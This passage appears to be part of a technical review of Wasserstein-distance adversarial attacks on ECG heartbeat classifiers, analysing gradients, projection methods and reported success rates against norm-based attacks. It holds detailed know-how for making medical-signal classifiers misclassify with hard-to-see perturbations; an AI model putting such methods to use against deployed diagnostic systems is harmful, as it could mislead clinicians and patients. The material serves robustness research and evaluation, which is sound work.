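An L∞ limit loose enough for the one-reading move would also let the attacker raise or lower every reading in the signal by 2. A W1 limit that allows the same move permits jitter of only 0.10. So the metric's supporters have a point, since relative to jitter, W1 penalizes short shifts of a sharp peak much less than L∞ does, and somewhat less than L2 does for shifts of up to four readings. It penalizes shifts of any length more than L1 does.

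Shifting the whole beat, by contrast, produces a large W1. If the beat starts and ends at the same level, moving all of it by one reading gives a W1 equal to the sum of every reading's distance from that level. For the same W1, the attacker could add alternating jitter twice as high as the beat's average distance from that level, which would ruin the trace. An attack limited only by W1 can therefore do a great deal of visible damage before it can delay the entire beat by even one reading.

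An attacker also cares about how much each change raises the model's loss. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the loss rises as reading i rises. Moving a small amount of earth from reading i to reading i + 1 adds the same amount to W1 and changes the loss by gᵢ₊₁ − gᵢ per unit moved. The attacker gets the largest increase in loss per unit of W1 by moving earth only across the gap where this difference is largest in absolute value, which puts an upward spike next to a downward one. Shifting a peak instead moves earth across every gap under the peak, in proportion to its height. Its effect on the loss per unit of W1 is a weighted average of the differences, which can't exceed the largest absolute difference. For small perturbations under a limit on W1 alone, a shift therefore can't raise the loss more than the best pair of neighbouring spikes.

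A shift can be as effective as jitter if the loss changes at the same rate across every gap between readings under the peak, as it might in a network that responds to the peak's timing but averages out fine detail. A shift can be more effective for larger perturbations, where the gradient at the original beat no longer predicts the loss, or if the attacker adds a penalty for roughness. Jitter should be more effective when the network reacts strongly to single readings, and more often at high sampling rates. Doubling the number of readings per second halves the Wasserstein distance for the fastest jitter, measured as mass times time, but doesn't change it for a 10-millisecond shift.

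A cap on the change at each reading prevents tall spikes, but it may not allow shifts. Moving the 1, 3, 1 peak by one reading changes some readings by 2, so a cap of 0.1 rules out the move but still allows jitter of 0.1 everywhere. A gentle wave that rises or falls by at most 0.05 per reading could move by two readings under the same cap. Wang and colleagues' two-step attack clips each reading to an L∞ limit before applying the Wasserstein limit, and the limits they report include 0.1 and 0.2. At those settings, the attack can shift the gently sloping parts of a heartbeat but can barely move its sharpest peak.

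## Is the distance differentiable, and what does its gradient do?

The earth mover's distance on a line is differentiable at almost every perturbation, but not at the unperturbed signal or at any balanced perturbation, which are the cases that matter most to an attacker. The formula adds up the absolute values of running sums, and the absolute value function has no derivative at zero, so the distance has a gradient only where every running sum is nonzero. Wessell nevertheless calls the distance "fully differentiable" and says that it behaves much like L2, and Wang and colleagues also describe the running-sum formula as differentiable.

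### Adding up signs

Raising reading k by a small amount raises every running sum from Sₖ onward by the same amount and leaves the earlier ones alone. Each positive sum then adds to the distance and each negative sum takes away from it, so

∂W1/∂δₖ = sign(Sₖ) + sign(Sₖ₊₁) + … + sign(Sₙ)

For δ = (0.2, −0.1, 0, −0.1), the running sums are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and W1 is 0.4. The first three sums have sign +1, but the fourth is zero and has no sign. If s stands for that missing sign, the gradient is (3 + s, 2 + s, 1 + s, s). Raising or lowering the last reading by 0.01 increases W1 to 0.41, so W1 has no derivative with respect to that reading at this point.

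W1 is a sum of convex terms, so it is convex, and every local minimum of W1 is a global one. At a kink, where the gradient is undefined, a convex function still has subgradients. A subgradient is the slope of a plane that touches the function at that point and never rises above it. Here, replacing the sign with any s between −1 and 1 gives a subgradient. At the unperturbed signal, every sign can be chosen this way, and setting them all to zero gives a subgradient of zero. A point has a zero subgradient exactly when it is a minimum (Royer, *Optimization for ML*).

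The kink shared by all balanced perturbations is easy to remove. The unknown s adds the same amount to every entry of the gradient, so subtracting the gradient's average removes s and leaves (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5). Martinez, Haurilet and colleagues (2016) derive this version in *Relaxed Earth Mover's Distances for Chain- and Tree-connected Spaces* because a step along it keeps the total amount of earth unchanged. They use it to train networks rather than to attack them. Neither Emory work describes such a correction.

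Without the correction, early readings can have much larger gradients than late ones. If all 96 running sums are positive, the first entry of the gradient is 96 and the last is 1. With the correction, if the first 95 sums are positive and the last is zero, the entries run from 47.5 down to −47.5. A gradient step then moves the first and last readings by equal amounts in opposite directions and hardly changes those in the middle.

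Judging by the numbers in the thesis, Wessell's attack may have used the value-distribution distance. If it did, each gradient entry would be 1/n or −1/n, with no bias towards early readings. The distance would still have a kink wherever two paired values were equal.

### Why attacks end up at the kinks

A random perturbation almost never lands on a kink, but an optimiser tends to move towards one. In a penalty attack, moving mass across a gap lowers the total loss only if it reduces the weighted misclassification term by more than it increases the distance. Otherwise, the optimal running sum at that gap is exactly zero, which is a kink. If this holds at every gap, the unperturbed signal is itself a local minimum among balanced changes. Squared L2 has no such threshold, because the first tiny change adds almost nothing to it.

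Software has to return some number at a kink. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, uses the subgradient of smallest magnitude for each elementary operation, according to its documentation page *Autograd mechanics*. For an absolute value at zero, that is zero. Combining these gives a valid subgradient of W1, but a step against it can increase the distance. For example, the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) has a W1 of 0.2. Its running sums are 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0, so PyTorch returns (2, 1, 1, 0). Subtracting 0.01 times this from the perturbation gives (0.08, −0.11, 0.09, −0.10), and W1 rises to 0.21. A smaller step would also increase it. Subtracting the subgradient's average from each of its entries gives (1, 0, 0, −1), and a step of 0.01 times that lowers W1 to 0.19.

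### Steps that don't shrink

The gradient of W1 depends only on the signs of the perturbation's running sums. Halving a perturbation doesn't change those signs, so the gradient is as large close to the minimum as far away. Suppose a running sum is 0.03 and each step of gradient descent moves it by 0.05 in the direction of zero. It goes from 0.03 to −0.02, then back to 0.03, and so on forever. Smaller steps make the oscillation smaller but don't stop it.

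*Subgradient Methods* (Boyd and Mutapcic, 2008) proves that with a fixed step size α, the lowest value found eventually comes within G²α/2 of the minimum, where G is an upper bound on the length of the subgradients. For 96 readings, G² is 1² + 2² + … + 96² = 299,536. A step size of 0.01 guarantees only that W1 gets below about 1,498, which is more than three times the distance for raising the whole beat by 0.1. Guaranteeing a W1 of 1 would require a step size of about seven millionths. Actual runs may do far better than this worst case.

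Steps that shrink in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the step number, converge to the minimum of a convex function, but slowly. Boyd and Mutapcic show that their bound guarantees a 1,000-fold reduction in the initial uncertainty only after at least a million steps.

When the attacker wants to bring a perturbation back inside a ball, the target distance is known, so Boris Polyak's rule can give a better step size, which is the excess distance divided by the squared length of the subgradient. Wang and colleagues instead use fixed steps and give up after a set number. In the four-reading example, W1 is 0.4 and the corrected gradient has a squared length of 5. If the ball's radius is 0.2, the step size is (0.4 − 0.2)/5 = 0.04, and the new perturbation is (0.14, −0.12, 0.02, −0.04), with a W1 of 0.2. One step is enough here because no running sum changes sign; otherwise the rule needs several.

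Wessell uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each reading's step by a running average of the recent size of its gradient. This largely cancels the imbalance between early and late readings. Adam also averages recent gradients, so a reading whose gradient keeps changing sign moves less. With Wessell's learning rate of 0.01 and 50 steps, a reading can typically move by no more than about 0.5, whether its gradient is 96 or 1.

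The evidence for Adam comes from other problems. Carlini and Wagner report in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam found equally good attacks on images, but Adam was much faster. Martinez and colleagues could not get earth mover's losses alone to converge with stochastic gradient descent on image classification, despite trying many settings. Adam converged with an approximate version of the distance on breathing signals, but that task was easier, so the optimiser may not explain the difference.

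### Smoother versions

Replacing |S| with √(S² + ε²) rounds off each kink. This overstates W1 by at most ε per reading, or 0.096 in total for 96 readings and an ε of 0.001. But the slope still changes from about −1 to 1 within a few thousandths of a unit, so the steps still have to be small.

Martinez and colleagues square the running sums instead, as do Hou, Yu and Samaras (2016) in *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks*. The gradient entry becomes 2(Sₖ + … + Sₙ), which shrinks with the perturbation. Both papers call the result EMD², but it is not the square of W1 or W2. For balanced perturbations it is the squared negative Sobolev norm, so it too penalises fast oscillation less than slow oscillation. When such a perturbation has 96 readings, plain gradient descent shrinks the slowest wave about 3,700 times as fast as the fastest jitter, so an attack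 that stops early would tend to leave jitter behind.

**The quadratic distance.** If T(τ) is the place in the original signal to which the optimal plan sends earth from time τ in the altered one, the gradient of W2² with respect to the altered signal at time t is

2 ∫₀ᵗ (τ − T(τ)) dτ

plus an arbitrary constant. Li and colleagues use this formula for earthquake signals. If the altered signal is the original delayed by 5 readings, the gradient rises by 10 per reading; if the delay is 1 reading, it rises by 2. The gradient of W1 rises by 1 per reading in both cases. Yang and colleagues compared a similar pair of shifted waves and found that W2 gave a smoother gradient than the Kantorovich-Rubinstein norm, which suits optimisers designed for smooth functions.

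This smoothness depends on treating the signal as continuous. If each reading's mass is concentrated at a single point, W2² equals W1 for moves of one time step, so W2² again has a kink at the unperturbed signal.

Another method, entropy-regularised transport, adds a term to the transport problem that favours spreading earth over many routes. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves the new problem by repeatedly rescaling a table, and also produces a smooth gradient. Even two identical signals then have a positive transport cost, because some earth is always moved. A parameter λ controls the accuracy. At the commonly cited value of λ = 10, the table entry for a move of d readings is about e^(−10d), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero when d exceeds about ten. Martinez and colleagues found that large values of λ were unusable at this precision. For a single signal there is little reason to accept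 these errors, since W1 has an exact formula.

### How normalising changes the gradient

If an attacker makes the signals positive and divides them by their totals, the chain rule changes the gradient. Let φₖ be the gradient with respect to the normalised reading, h the function that makes readings positive, and M the total after applying h. The gradient with respect to the original reading fₖ is

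h′(fₖ) · (φₖ − φ̄) / M

where φ̄ is the average of φ, weighted by the normalised altered signal. This holds for both W1 and W2².

Adding a constant gives h′ = 1. If every reading in the four-reading example starts at 2 after adding the constant, M is 8 and the W1 gradient becomes (0.18, 0.06, −0.07, −0.19), which is close to the corrected gradient divided by 8. Normalising also removes the kink shared by all balanced perturbations, because it makes the two totals always equal.

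Other scalings distort the gradient. Squaring gives h′ = 2f, so a reading at zero receives no gradient. Yang and colleagues warn that this can hide weak reflections. Exponential scaling gives h′ = b · exp(bf), so peaks receive much larger gradients than dips.

Even the order of operations matters. Li and colleagues square their signals and add a small constant, because T isn't well defined where a signal stays at zero. If they add the constant before dividing by the total, the two signals get different amounts of extra earth, which then has to be moved. When they added it after dividing, the error in their map of wave speeds fell to 10.4% of its starting value in 40 steps, compared with 80 steps to reach 8.4% when they added it before.

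### L2, L∞ and the cost of each measure

The gradient of the L2 norm is the perturbation δ divided by its length, so the norm is differentiable everywhere except at δ = 0. Elsewhere the gradient always has length 1, so it doesn't shrink as δ approaches zero. Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems by minimising the squared L2 norm, whose gradient is 2δ. Wessell writes the norm unsquared but calls it fully differentiable.

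L∞ has a different problem. Its gradient acts only on the largest change, so if one reading has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, the second gets no penalty. The optimiser reduces the first, the second becomes the largest, and the two take turns. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

Σ (|δᵢ| − τ)⁺

where ⁺ means that negative values count as zero. They start with τ = 1 and multiply it by 0.9 whenever all the changes fall below it. Their printed formula leaves out the absolute value, which *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) includes. Wessell's formula leaves it out as well. If the program does the same, the thesis's L∞ attack can lower readings without any penalty, which would make it a poor baseline.

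A gradient that makes optimisation difficult can also cause attacks to fail, which makes a network look safer than it is. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) applies the threshold trick to another distance that depends on a maximum, and the attacks succeed more often against the same networks. Similarly, in a comparison of W1 and L2 attacks, one may do better only because its distance is easier to optimise.

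| Measure | Gradient entry for reading k | Where it has kinks | Work for n readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | δₖ / ‖δ‖ | Zero perturbation | One pass |
| L∞ | ±1 for the largest change, otherwise 0 | Ties for the largest change | One pass |
| W1 | Sum of the signs of Sₖ to Sₙ | Any running sum of zero | Two passes |
| Squared running sums | 2(Sₖ + … + Sₙ) | None | Two passes |
| W2², continuous positive signals | 2 ∫ (τ − T(τ)) dτ | None | About n log n |
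| Entropy-regularised | From the Sinkhorn scaling factors | None | About n² per iteration |

Yang and colleagues report that computing W2 signal by signal takes about as long as computing L2. The Sinkhorn algorithm can be much slower. For a batch of 512 examples on a tree with 1,374 nodes, Martinez and colleagues needed 7.51 seconds to run 100 iterations on a CPU, compared with 0.126 seconds for squared running sums. On a GPU, the times were closer, at 89 and 25 milliseconds.

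For a single heartbeat, computing W1 takes a few hundred additions, while one pass through the simplest network in the Emory works takes over half a million multiplications, so an attack's running time depends more on the number of steps than on computing the distance. Wang and colleagues found that their attack took longer than ordinary PGD because it runs a separate gradient descent to return to the ball. The extra time was negligible when the Wasserstein and L∞ limits were about equal.

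## How is the distance built into an attack?

Wessell's attack uses the earth mover's distance as a penalty on large changes. Wang and colleagues' attack sets a limit on the distance, so it also needs a way to bring points beyond that limit back within it.

### The distance as a penalty

Wessell searches for the perturbation that minimises

W1(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

where f(x′) = max( highest other score − target score, −κ )

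The number κ is a confidence margin. The function f stops falling once the target class's score exceeds the highest other score by κ, so with κ = 0 a tie is enough. A larger margin makes the perturbation somewhat larger but leaves the altered beat further from the point where the label would flip back. Wessell tried margins up to 20 and found little benefit above 2.

Suppose f falls linearly, and the most efficient change to a beat lowers it by 4 for each unit of W1. One more unit then changes the objective by 1 − 4c. If c is below 0.25, any change raises the objective, so the best perturbation is none. If c is above 0.25, each further unit lowers the objective until f reaches its minimum. So c mainly determines whether a beat is perturbed, rather than by how much, and the threshold differs between beats. The unsquared L2 norm that Wessell uses for comparison also has a threshold, but at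 a different c. Wessell found that the right c varied with the distance, the network and the dataset, and tried values from 0.0005 to 20.

In this simplified picture, raising c past the threshold doesn't enlarge the perturbation, because f stays constant once it reaches its floor. But Wessell reports that perturbations keep growing with c after the success rate has reached 100%. This may be partly because real networks aren't linear, though it also suggests that 50 steps are too few for the optimiser to settle. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest successful c for each image, whereas Wessell used one c for a batch of 100 beats. This probably gives the beats that are easiest to attack larger perturbations than they need.

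The printed algorithm starts from random noise with a standard deviation of 1 at every reading. Wessell's 50 steps can move each reading by only about 0.5, so an average change of at least 0.40 per reading would remain. The L1 for a whole beat would then be about 38, far above the average of 0.197 mentioned earlier. The program therefore probably started from much weaker noise.

### Mixing the two distances

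Wessell also tried a mixed objective, which replaces W1 with

D = (1 − α) · L2 + α · W1

Setting α to 0 gives the L2 attack and setting it to 1 gives the Wasserstein attack. The thesis tests both settings and five values in between, always with κ = 0. Wessell mixes the two distances on the grounds that they capture different aspects of similarity.

There is a good case for combining W1 with L2. Raising one reading by 1 and lowering the next by 1 gives a W1 of 1 and an L2 of 1.41. Spreading the same change over 48 neighbouring pairs, each up and down by 1/48, still gives a W1 of 1, but L2 falls to 0.20. W1 alone therefore doesn't distinguish a glaring double spike from a faint ripple, while the L2 term penalises the spike more. The W1 term discourages slow drifts, which L2 penalises like any other change.

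The effect of α depends on the scales of the two distances. The half-and-half perturbation from earlier raises the first 48 readings by 0.1 and lowers the rest. With the running-sum formula and α = 0.1, W1 contributes 23.0 to D and L2 contributes only 0.88. But the thesis's numbers suggest that Wessell's program used the value-distribution distance. For 96 readings, that distance is at most about a tenth of L2, so L2 would supply over half of D even at α = 0.9.

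### The distance as a limit

Wasserstein PGD, the attack by Wang and colleagues, repeats the update

x′ ← P( x′ + η · ∇L(x′, y) )

η is the step size, and P brings the result back into the Wasserstein ball. The printed update uses the gradient itself, whereas ordinary PGD uses only its signs. To apply P, the program calculates W1 between the altered beat and the original. If W1 is above the limit, it takes a small step against the gradient of W1 and checks again. It stops once W1 is below the limit, or returns "False" after a set number of attempts.

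The paper's formal definition of P appears to contain a misprint. As written, P returns the point in the ball with the smallest Wasserstein distance to x, the original beat. P would therefore always return x, and the attack would never change the beat. The definition presumably should measure distance to the beat after the gradient step.

Wang and colleagues found that this descent could be slow and could end at a poor solution, so they added a clip before it. The two-step version first clips every reading to within a fixed L∞ limit of its original value, then descends on W1 from there. They show two altered versions of one beat, both at a Wasserstein distance of 0.99, and the one made with the clip looks closer to the original. A single pair is weak evidence, but the result is expected because the clip removes tall spikes that a limit on W1 allows. The comparison also counts against using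 the Wasserstein distance alone, since the two changes were the same size by that measure but not equally visible.

The procedure does not restore the L∞ limit after the descent, so the finished beat may be outside the L∞ ball even though it is inside the Wasserstein ball. In the earlier PyTorch example, a single step took one reading's change from −0.10 to −0.11.

### A point inside the ball is not always the nearest one

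In ordinary PGD, clipping returns the nearest allowed point, which keeps as much of the gradient step as the limit allows. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their descent may not find the nearest point. It follows the slope of W1, which changes abruptly whenever a running sum changes sign, and it can overshoot the boundary.

For example, suppose a gradient step produces the perturbation (0.3, −0.28, −0.02). Its running sums are 0.3, 0.02 and 0, so W1 is 0.32. If the limit is 0.2, the nearest allowed perturbation is (0.2, −0.2, 0), which is a Euclidean distance of 0.13 away. Even with the corrected gradient, which keeps the total unchanged, descent with a step size of 0.05 takes five steps and ends at (0.15, −0.18, 0.03). W1 is then 0.18 and the perturbation has moved 0.19, so the attack has lost more of its progress than the limit required.

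The nearest point is not hard to calculate. Let w be the perturbation after the gradient step, and let the unknowns be the running sums of the perturbation that replaces it. Each reading's change is the difference between two successive sums, so the task is to

minimise Σ (wᵢ − Sᵢ + Sᵢ₋₁)² subject to |S₁| + … + |Sₙ₋₁| ≤ ε

with S₀ and Sₙ fixed at zero to keep the perturbation balanced. This is a quadratic programme with an L1 constraint. It is convex and has only 95 unknowns for a 96-reading beat, so a standard solver can handle it. Adding the condition |Sᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁| ≤ 0.1 for every i enforces an L∞ limit at the same time, which would replace both stages of the two-step projection. Neither Emory work tries this.

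An attack can also work entirely on the running sums. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wegel, Assion and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach for images, where the unknowns are flows, the amounts of brightness that pass between neighbouring pixels. It uses a theorem, credited there to Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, that W1 equals the smallest L1 norm of any flow that turns one image into the other. Many flows can produce the same change in an image because brightness can take different routes, but on a line, such as a time series, there is only one, and it is the list of running sums, apart from its sign.

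A ball in W1 then becomes an ordinary L1 ball, and returning to it is simple for a signal. The program moves every running sum toward zero by the same amount, stopping any that reach zero, until their absolute values add up to the limit. In the example above, 0.3 and 0.02 become 0.2 and 0, which happens to be the exact answer. In general, the result is the nearest point when distance is measured between running sums rather than readings. In first experiments on images, with both attacks capped at 30 steps, Wegel and colleagues' method was about 160 times faster than the original Wasserstein attack, but its perturbations were about 1.2 times larger in W1.

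### The original attack on images

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter's attack cut a network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3% at a radius of 0.1. That radius allows a tenth of the image's mass to move by one pixel, or a twentieth to move by two.

A grid of pixels has no running-sum formula for the distance, so projecting an image onto the ball means finding both the new image and a transport plan that shows it is close enough. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels in each colour channel, so a full plan has over a million entries per channel. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter let mass move only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood and added an entropy term to the objective. With that term, the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j is the product of a factor for i, a factor for j and a factor that falls with the distance between them. This leaves only about two numbers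 to find per pixel, plus one that sets how strongly distance matters. The method is called projected Sinkhorn because it updates each group of numbers in turn, much like the ordinary Sinkhorn algorithm.

Entropy regularisation thus makes the projection practical to compute, but only approximate. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, measured the error on two random lists of 400 numbers that were 0.797 apart. Projecting one list onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should leave them 0.5 apart. Projected Sinkhorn left them 0.267 apart, or 0.402 and 0.437 with smaller entropy terms, and it broke down numerically when the term was smaller still. With a radius of 1, the list was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the method moved it to between 0.356 and 0.555 from the centre.

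PGD projects after every step. If each projection moves the image back towards the original by more than the gradient step moved it away, the attack makes no progress. Wu and colleagues saw this happen with small steps, which barely reduced the network's accuracy.

### Stronger versions

Wu and colleagues search over transport plans instead of images. Each row of a plan shows where one pixel's mass goes. With a fixed penalty on transport, a program can solve each row separately. It then adjusts the penalty until the total transport meets the limit, which usually takes 15 rounds. This finds the nearest plan exactly, but not necessarily the nearest image.

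They also tried the Frank-Wolfe method, which needs no projection. At each step, it finds the allowed plan that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear, then moves part of the way towards it. The table shows the accuracy after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and ImageNet contains larger photographs.

| Images and radius | Projected Sinkhorn, best setting | PGD with exact projection | Frank-Wolfe |
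|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.2% | 63.4% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet (100 images), 0.005 | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the exact attack did about as much damage at a radius of 0.005 as Wong, Schmidt and Kolter had reported at 0.1, though not necessarily against the same network. An inaccurate projection can therefore make a network look far more robust than it is. Nobody knows how much this weakens Wasserstein PGD, because Wang and colleagues don't compare its projection with an exact one. Its success rate sometimes falls when they loosen a limit, which suggests that the search misses the best points. A larger ball contains every point of the smaller one, so a search that found the best point could never do worse.

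The perturbations from the accurate attacks also looked different from those of Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, which followed the shapes in the original image and might look natural as a result. Wu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the large entropy term, and reproduced it by increasing the term in their own method. With little or no entropy, the perturbations were sparse and moved only a few pixels. This fits the earlier argument that, for heartbeats, a limit on W1 alone favours a spike next to a dip.

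Pixels must stay between 0 and 1, and Wong, Schmidt and Kolter clipped any that did not. Clipping removes mass, so the original and perturbed images no longer have equal totals and the Wasserstein distance between them is undefined. Wu and colleagues fix this with a separate correction at the end, which weakens their attack somewhat. Without the correction, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.005 would be 0.2% instead of 3.4%.

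In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) found that clipping had done little harm in the original attack only because the attack was weak. It often used less than half of the allowed Wasserstein distance, so clipped images rarely exceeded it. When they combined a stronger attack with the original projection and clipping, the images exceeded the allowed distance by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%. They therefore changed the Sinkhorn updates so that the projection enforces the distance limit and the pixel limits together.

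Hu and colleagues also found that the definition of the ball put no limit on dimming an image. The distance divided each image by its total brightness before comparing, so a dimmed image was at distance zero from the original. Dividing every pixel by 30 made a supposedly robust network misclassify 86% of the MNIST test images. They fixed this by requiring the total to stay the same. An attack on heartbeats that adds a constant to the signal and then divides by the total would need the same rule. Without it, if the constant is 2, halving the height of the beat and lowering it by 1 would leave the distance at zero.

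Hu and colleagues also improved the gradient step. The original attack used only the sign of the gradient and so moved every pixel by the same amount, whereas theirs used the gradient's full direction and took larger steps. Against an MNIST network trained to resist the original attack, at one medium radius, larger steps alone lowered accuracy from 94% to 88%, and adding the full direction lowered it to 39%. The average radius needed to fool an ordinary MNIST network fell from 0.443 to 0.135, while the running time rose only from 34 to 38 minutes. This evidence supports using the gradient itself, as Wang and colleagues do, at least in their printed update.

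### Work from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers on attacks use Wasserstein distances to measure changes to a whole collection of inputs, rather than to limit how far mass moves within one signal. In a *distributional* attack, the limit applies to the collection as a whole. With 1,000 heartbeats and an average allowance of 0.1 each, the attacker could change ten heartbeats by 10 each and leave the other 990 alone. Each individual change is still measured another way, often with a norm. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) uses a limit of this kind. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) collects altered versions of each input from existing attacks, then decides how to divide the allowance among them. One of those attacks is called W-PGD, but it is not the Emory method. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained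 Data Perturbations* (2026) shifts an entire population until it meets a chosen condition, while keeping W2 from the original population as small as possible.

The design most similar to Wessell's is in *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025), which adapts the Carlini-Wagner attack to persistence diagrams, sets of points that record the scales at which features such as holes appear and disappear in the data. The attack minimises the Wasserstein distance between the original and altered diagrams minus a weighted loss, so it also treats the distance as a penalty. But this distance measures how far points move in the diagram, so a small value does not directly indicate how the waveform looks.

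*Discrete Optimal Transport Is a Strong Audio Adversarial Attack* (Selitskiy, Shahriyar and Prakasan, 2025) uses transport to build the attack itself. The method matches short frames of synthetic speech to frames of genuine speech, shifts the synthetic frames towards their matches and turns the result back into sound that gets past detectors of fake voices. Transport determines where the frames go but does not limit the size of the change. *GENADA* (2026), a framework for attacking time-series classifiers, still describes attacks in terms of an ε-ball and lists PGD and the fast gradient sign method as the standard baselines.

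### Signals with several channels

A hospital ECG usually has twelve leads, each recording the heart from a different angle. Earth could then move between leads as well as along the time axis, and the running-sum formula no longer applies. Wang and colleagues name only two cases in which the Wasserstein distance has a closed form, one-dimensional inputs and Gaussian distributions, and leave signals with several channels to future work. (Martinez and colleagues' formula for trees is another case, but leads and time steps form a grid with loops.)

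The distance can still be computed without a closed form. For twelve leads of 96 readings, a full transport plan has about 1.3 million entries. If mass can move only between successive readings and between adjacent leads, Wegel and colleagues' flow approach needs just 2,196 unknowns, and finding the smallest flow is a linear programme. The attacker must choose how heavily to weight moving a unit of mass to another lead relative to delaying it by one reading, because the physics of the heart doesn't determine this.

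The image attacks avoid this decision by keeping mass within its own colour channel. Hu and colleagues calculate separate distances for red, green and blue and add them. For an ECG, this would mean applying the running-sum formula to each lead and adding the results, which is exact and fast. However, it ignores how the leads are related. Delaying a peak in one lead would produce about a twelfth as much distance as delaying it in all twelve, although a cardiologist might find it much stranger. In a standard recording, lead II should equal the sum of leads I and III, so changing only one of them would break this equality, which software can easily check.

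The *sliced* Wasserstein distance is another substitute. It projects two sets of points onto many random lines, computes the one-dimensional distance on each line and averages the results. *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory* (2023) uses it in a defence, to compare a network's internal representations of original and altered inputs. To apply it to an ECG, one could treat each moment as a point whose coordinates are the time and the twelve voltages. The result would depend on the weight given to time relative to voltage, as with transport between points for a single channel.

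Wang and colleagues suggest starting with the Gaussian case. For two Gaussians in d dimensions that spread equally in all directions, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the formula is

W2² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + d · (σ₁ − σ₂)²

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026), a paper on robustness in machine learning, uses this version to project a Gaussian back into a Wasserstein ball. The projection is easy because the formula involves only a mean and a covariance. The formula suits waveforms badly for the same reason, since the mean and covariance of the voltages in a recording, like the value-distribution distance, don't depend on when each value occurs.

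## Do measured distances and success rates favour it over norms?

The published measurements don't favour the Wasserstein distance over norms. Wang and colleagues report that their attack succeeds more often than ordinary PGD at the same perturbation scale, but this comparison only measures how well each search works. In Wessell's tables, the Wasserstein attack changes the heartbeats at least as much as the L2 attack does by every measure except the Wasserstein distance.

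### Success rates of Wasserstein PGD

Both works attack the same four kinds of network. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) feeds every reading of a beat into every unit of its first layer. The convolutional network (CNN), the fully convolutional network (FCN) and the residual network (ResNet) slide small filters along the beat, and the ResNet also has connections that skip layers. The four networks correctly classify 92.8% to 93.9% of unaltered test beats in ECG5000 and 88.5% to 99.3% in ECGFiveDays.

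Wang and colleagues tried many combinations of an L∞ limit and a Wasserstein limit. Their highest success rates were 100% on ECG5000, 62% on ECG200 and 74% on ECGFiveDays. They give two reasons for the higher rate on ECG5000. It has five classes, so any of four wrong labels counts as a success. Its classes also overlap more on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together. The first reason is sound. The second is weaker because the networks classify ECG5000 more accurately than ECG200, so overlap on the map evidently doesn't make the classes hard for the networks to tell apart.

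Wasserstein PGD's 62% success rate is low for an attacker with full access to the network. Wessell's penalty attack reached 100% in most cases, whether it used norms or the Wasserstein distance. The penalty attack has no size limit, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But when the limits on Wasserstein PGD were loosened, its success rate rose at first, then levelled off or fell instead of approaching 100%.

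*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, treats such a fall as a sign that the attack is probably flawed. It adds that any attack should eventually reach 100% success with no limit on perturbation size, since it could at least turn the input into a genuine member of another class. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to a search that becomes ineffective when the allowed region is large. An attacker could easily prevent the fall by keeping every successful example found under a tighter limit, since it also satisfies the looser one.

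Clipping to an L∞ limit before the Wasserstein step generally raised the success rate, though the gain depended on the limit chosen. This gain must also come from a better search, because clipping only narrows the attacker's options and couldn't help an attack that already found the best point in the Wasserstein ball.

The time measurements cover the CNN and the FCN on ECG200 and ECG5000. The extra time over ordinary PGD became negligible when the Wasserstein and L∞ limits were about equal, which is odd under the running-sum formula. Alternating changes of 0.1 on a 96-reading beat have a W1 of 4.8, so with a Wasserstein limit of 0.1, the second step should still have to correct a lot after the clip. The value-distribution distance can never exceed the largest change to a single reading. If the program used that distance, equal limits would make the second step redundant, and the attack would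 be a version of ordinary PGD. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because the success rate should then stay level once the Wasserstein limit passes the L∞ limit, but the paper reports that it falls.

### Appearance at equal success

Wang and colleagues compare their attack, Wasserstein PGD, with L∞ PGD in two ways. The first is a visual comparison at the same success rate. They plotted three randomly selected beats with the perturbations from both attacks and judged that those from Wasserstein PGD were "smaller and more indistinguishable". They give no distances for these pairs, and nobody outside the project judged them.

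Even if the judgement is right, the measure of size may not be the cause, because the two attacks also use different updates. Ordinary PGD moves every reading by the same amount, whereas the Wasserstein PGD update, as printed in the paper, barely moves readings that have little effect on the loss. The paper doesn't include an L∞ attack with that same update, which might look just as smooth.

Wessell drew a similar plot for one ECG200 beat, with all the attacks at the same success rate. The L∞ attack again made the most visible change, but the L2 attack, not the Wasserstein attack, stayed closest to the original. One beat is weak evidence, but it suggests that L∞ is an easy baseline to outperform and that L2 would have been a harder test for Wasserstein PGD.

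### Success at equal scale

The second comparison holds the scale constant. A radius of 0.1 means different things for the two distances, so Wang and colleagues measured the L∞ norm of every example that Wasserstein PGD produced at a given setting and used the largest as the radius for ordinary PGD. Wasserstein PGD had the higher success rate in most settings, which they take as evidence that it is more effective at the same scale.

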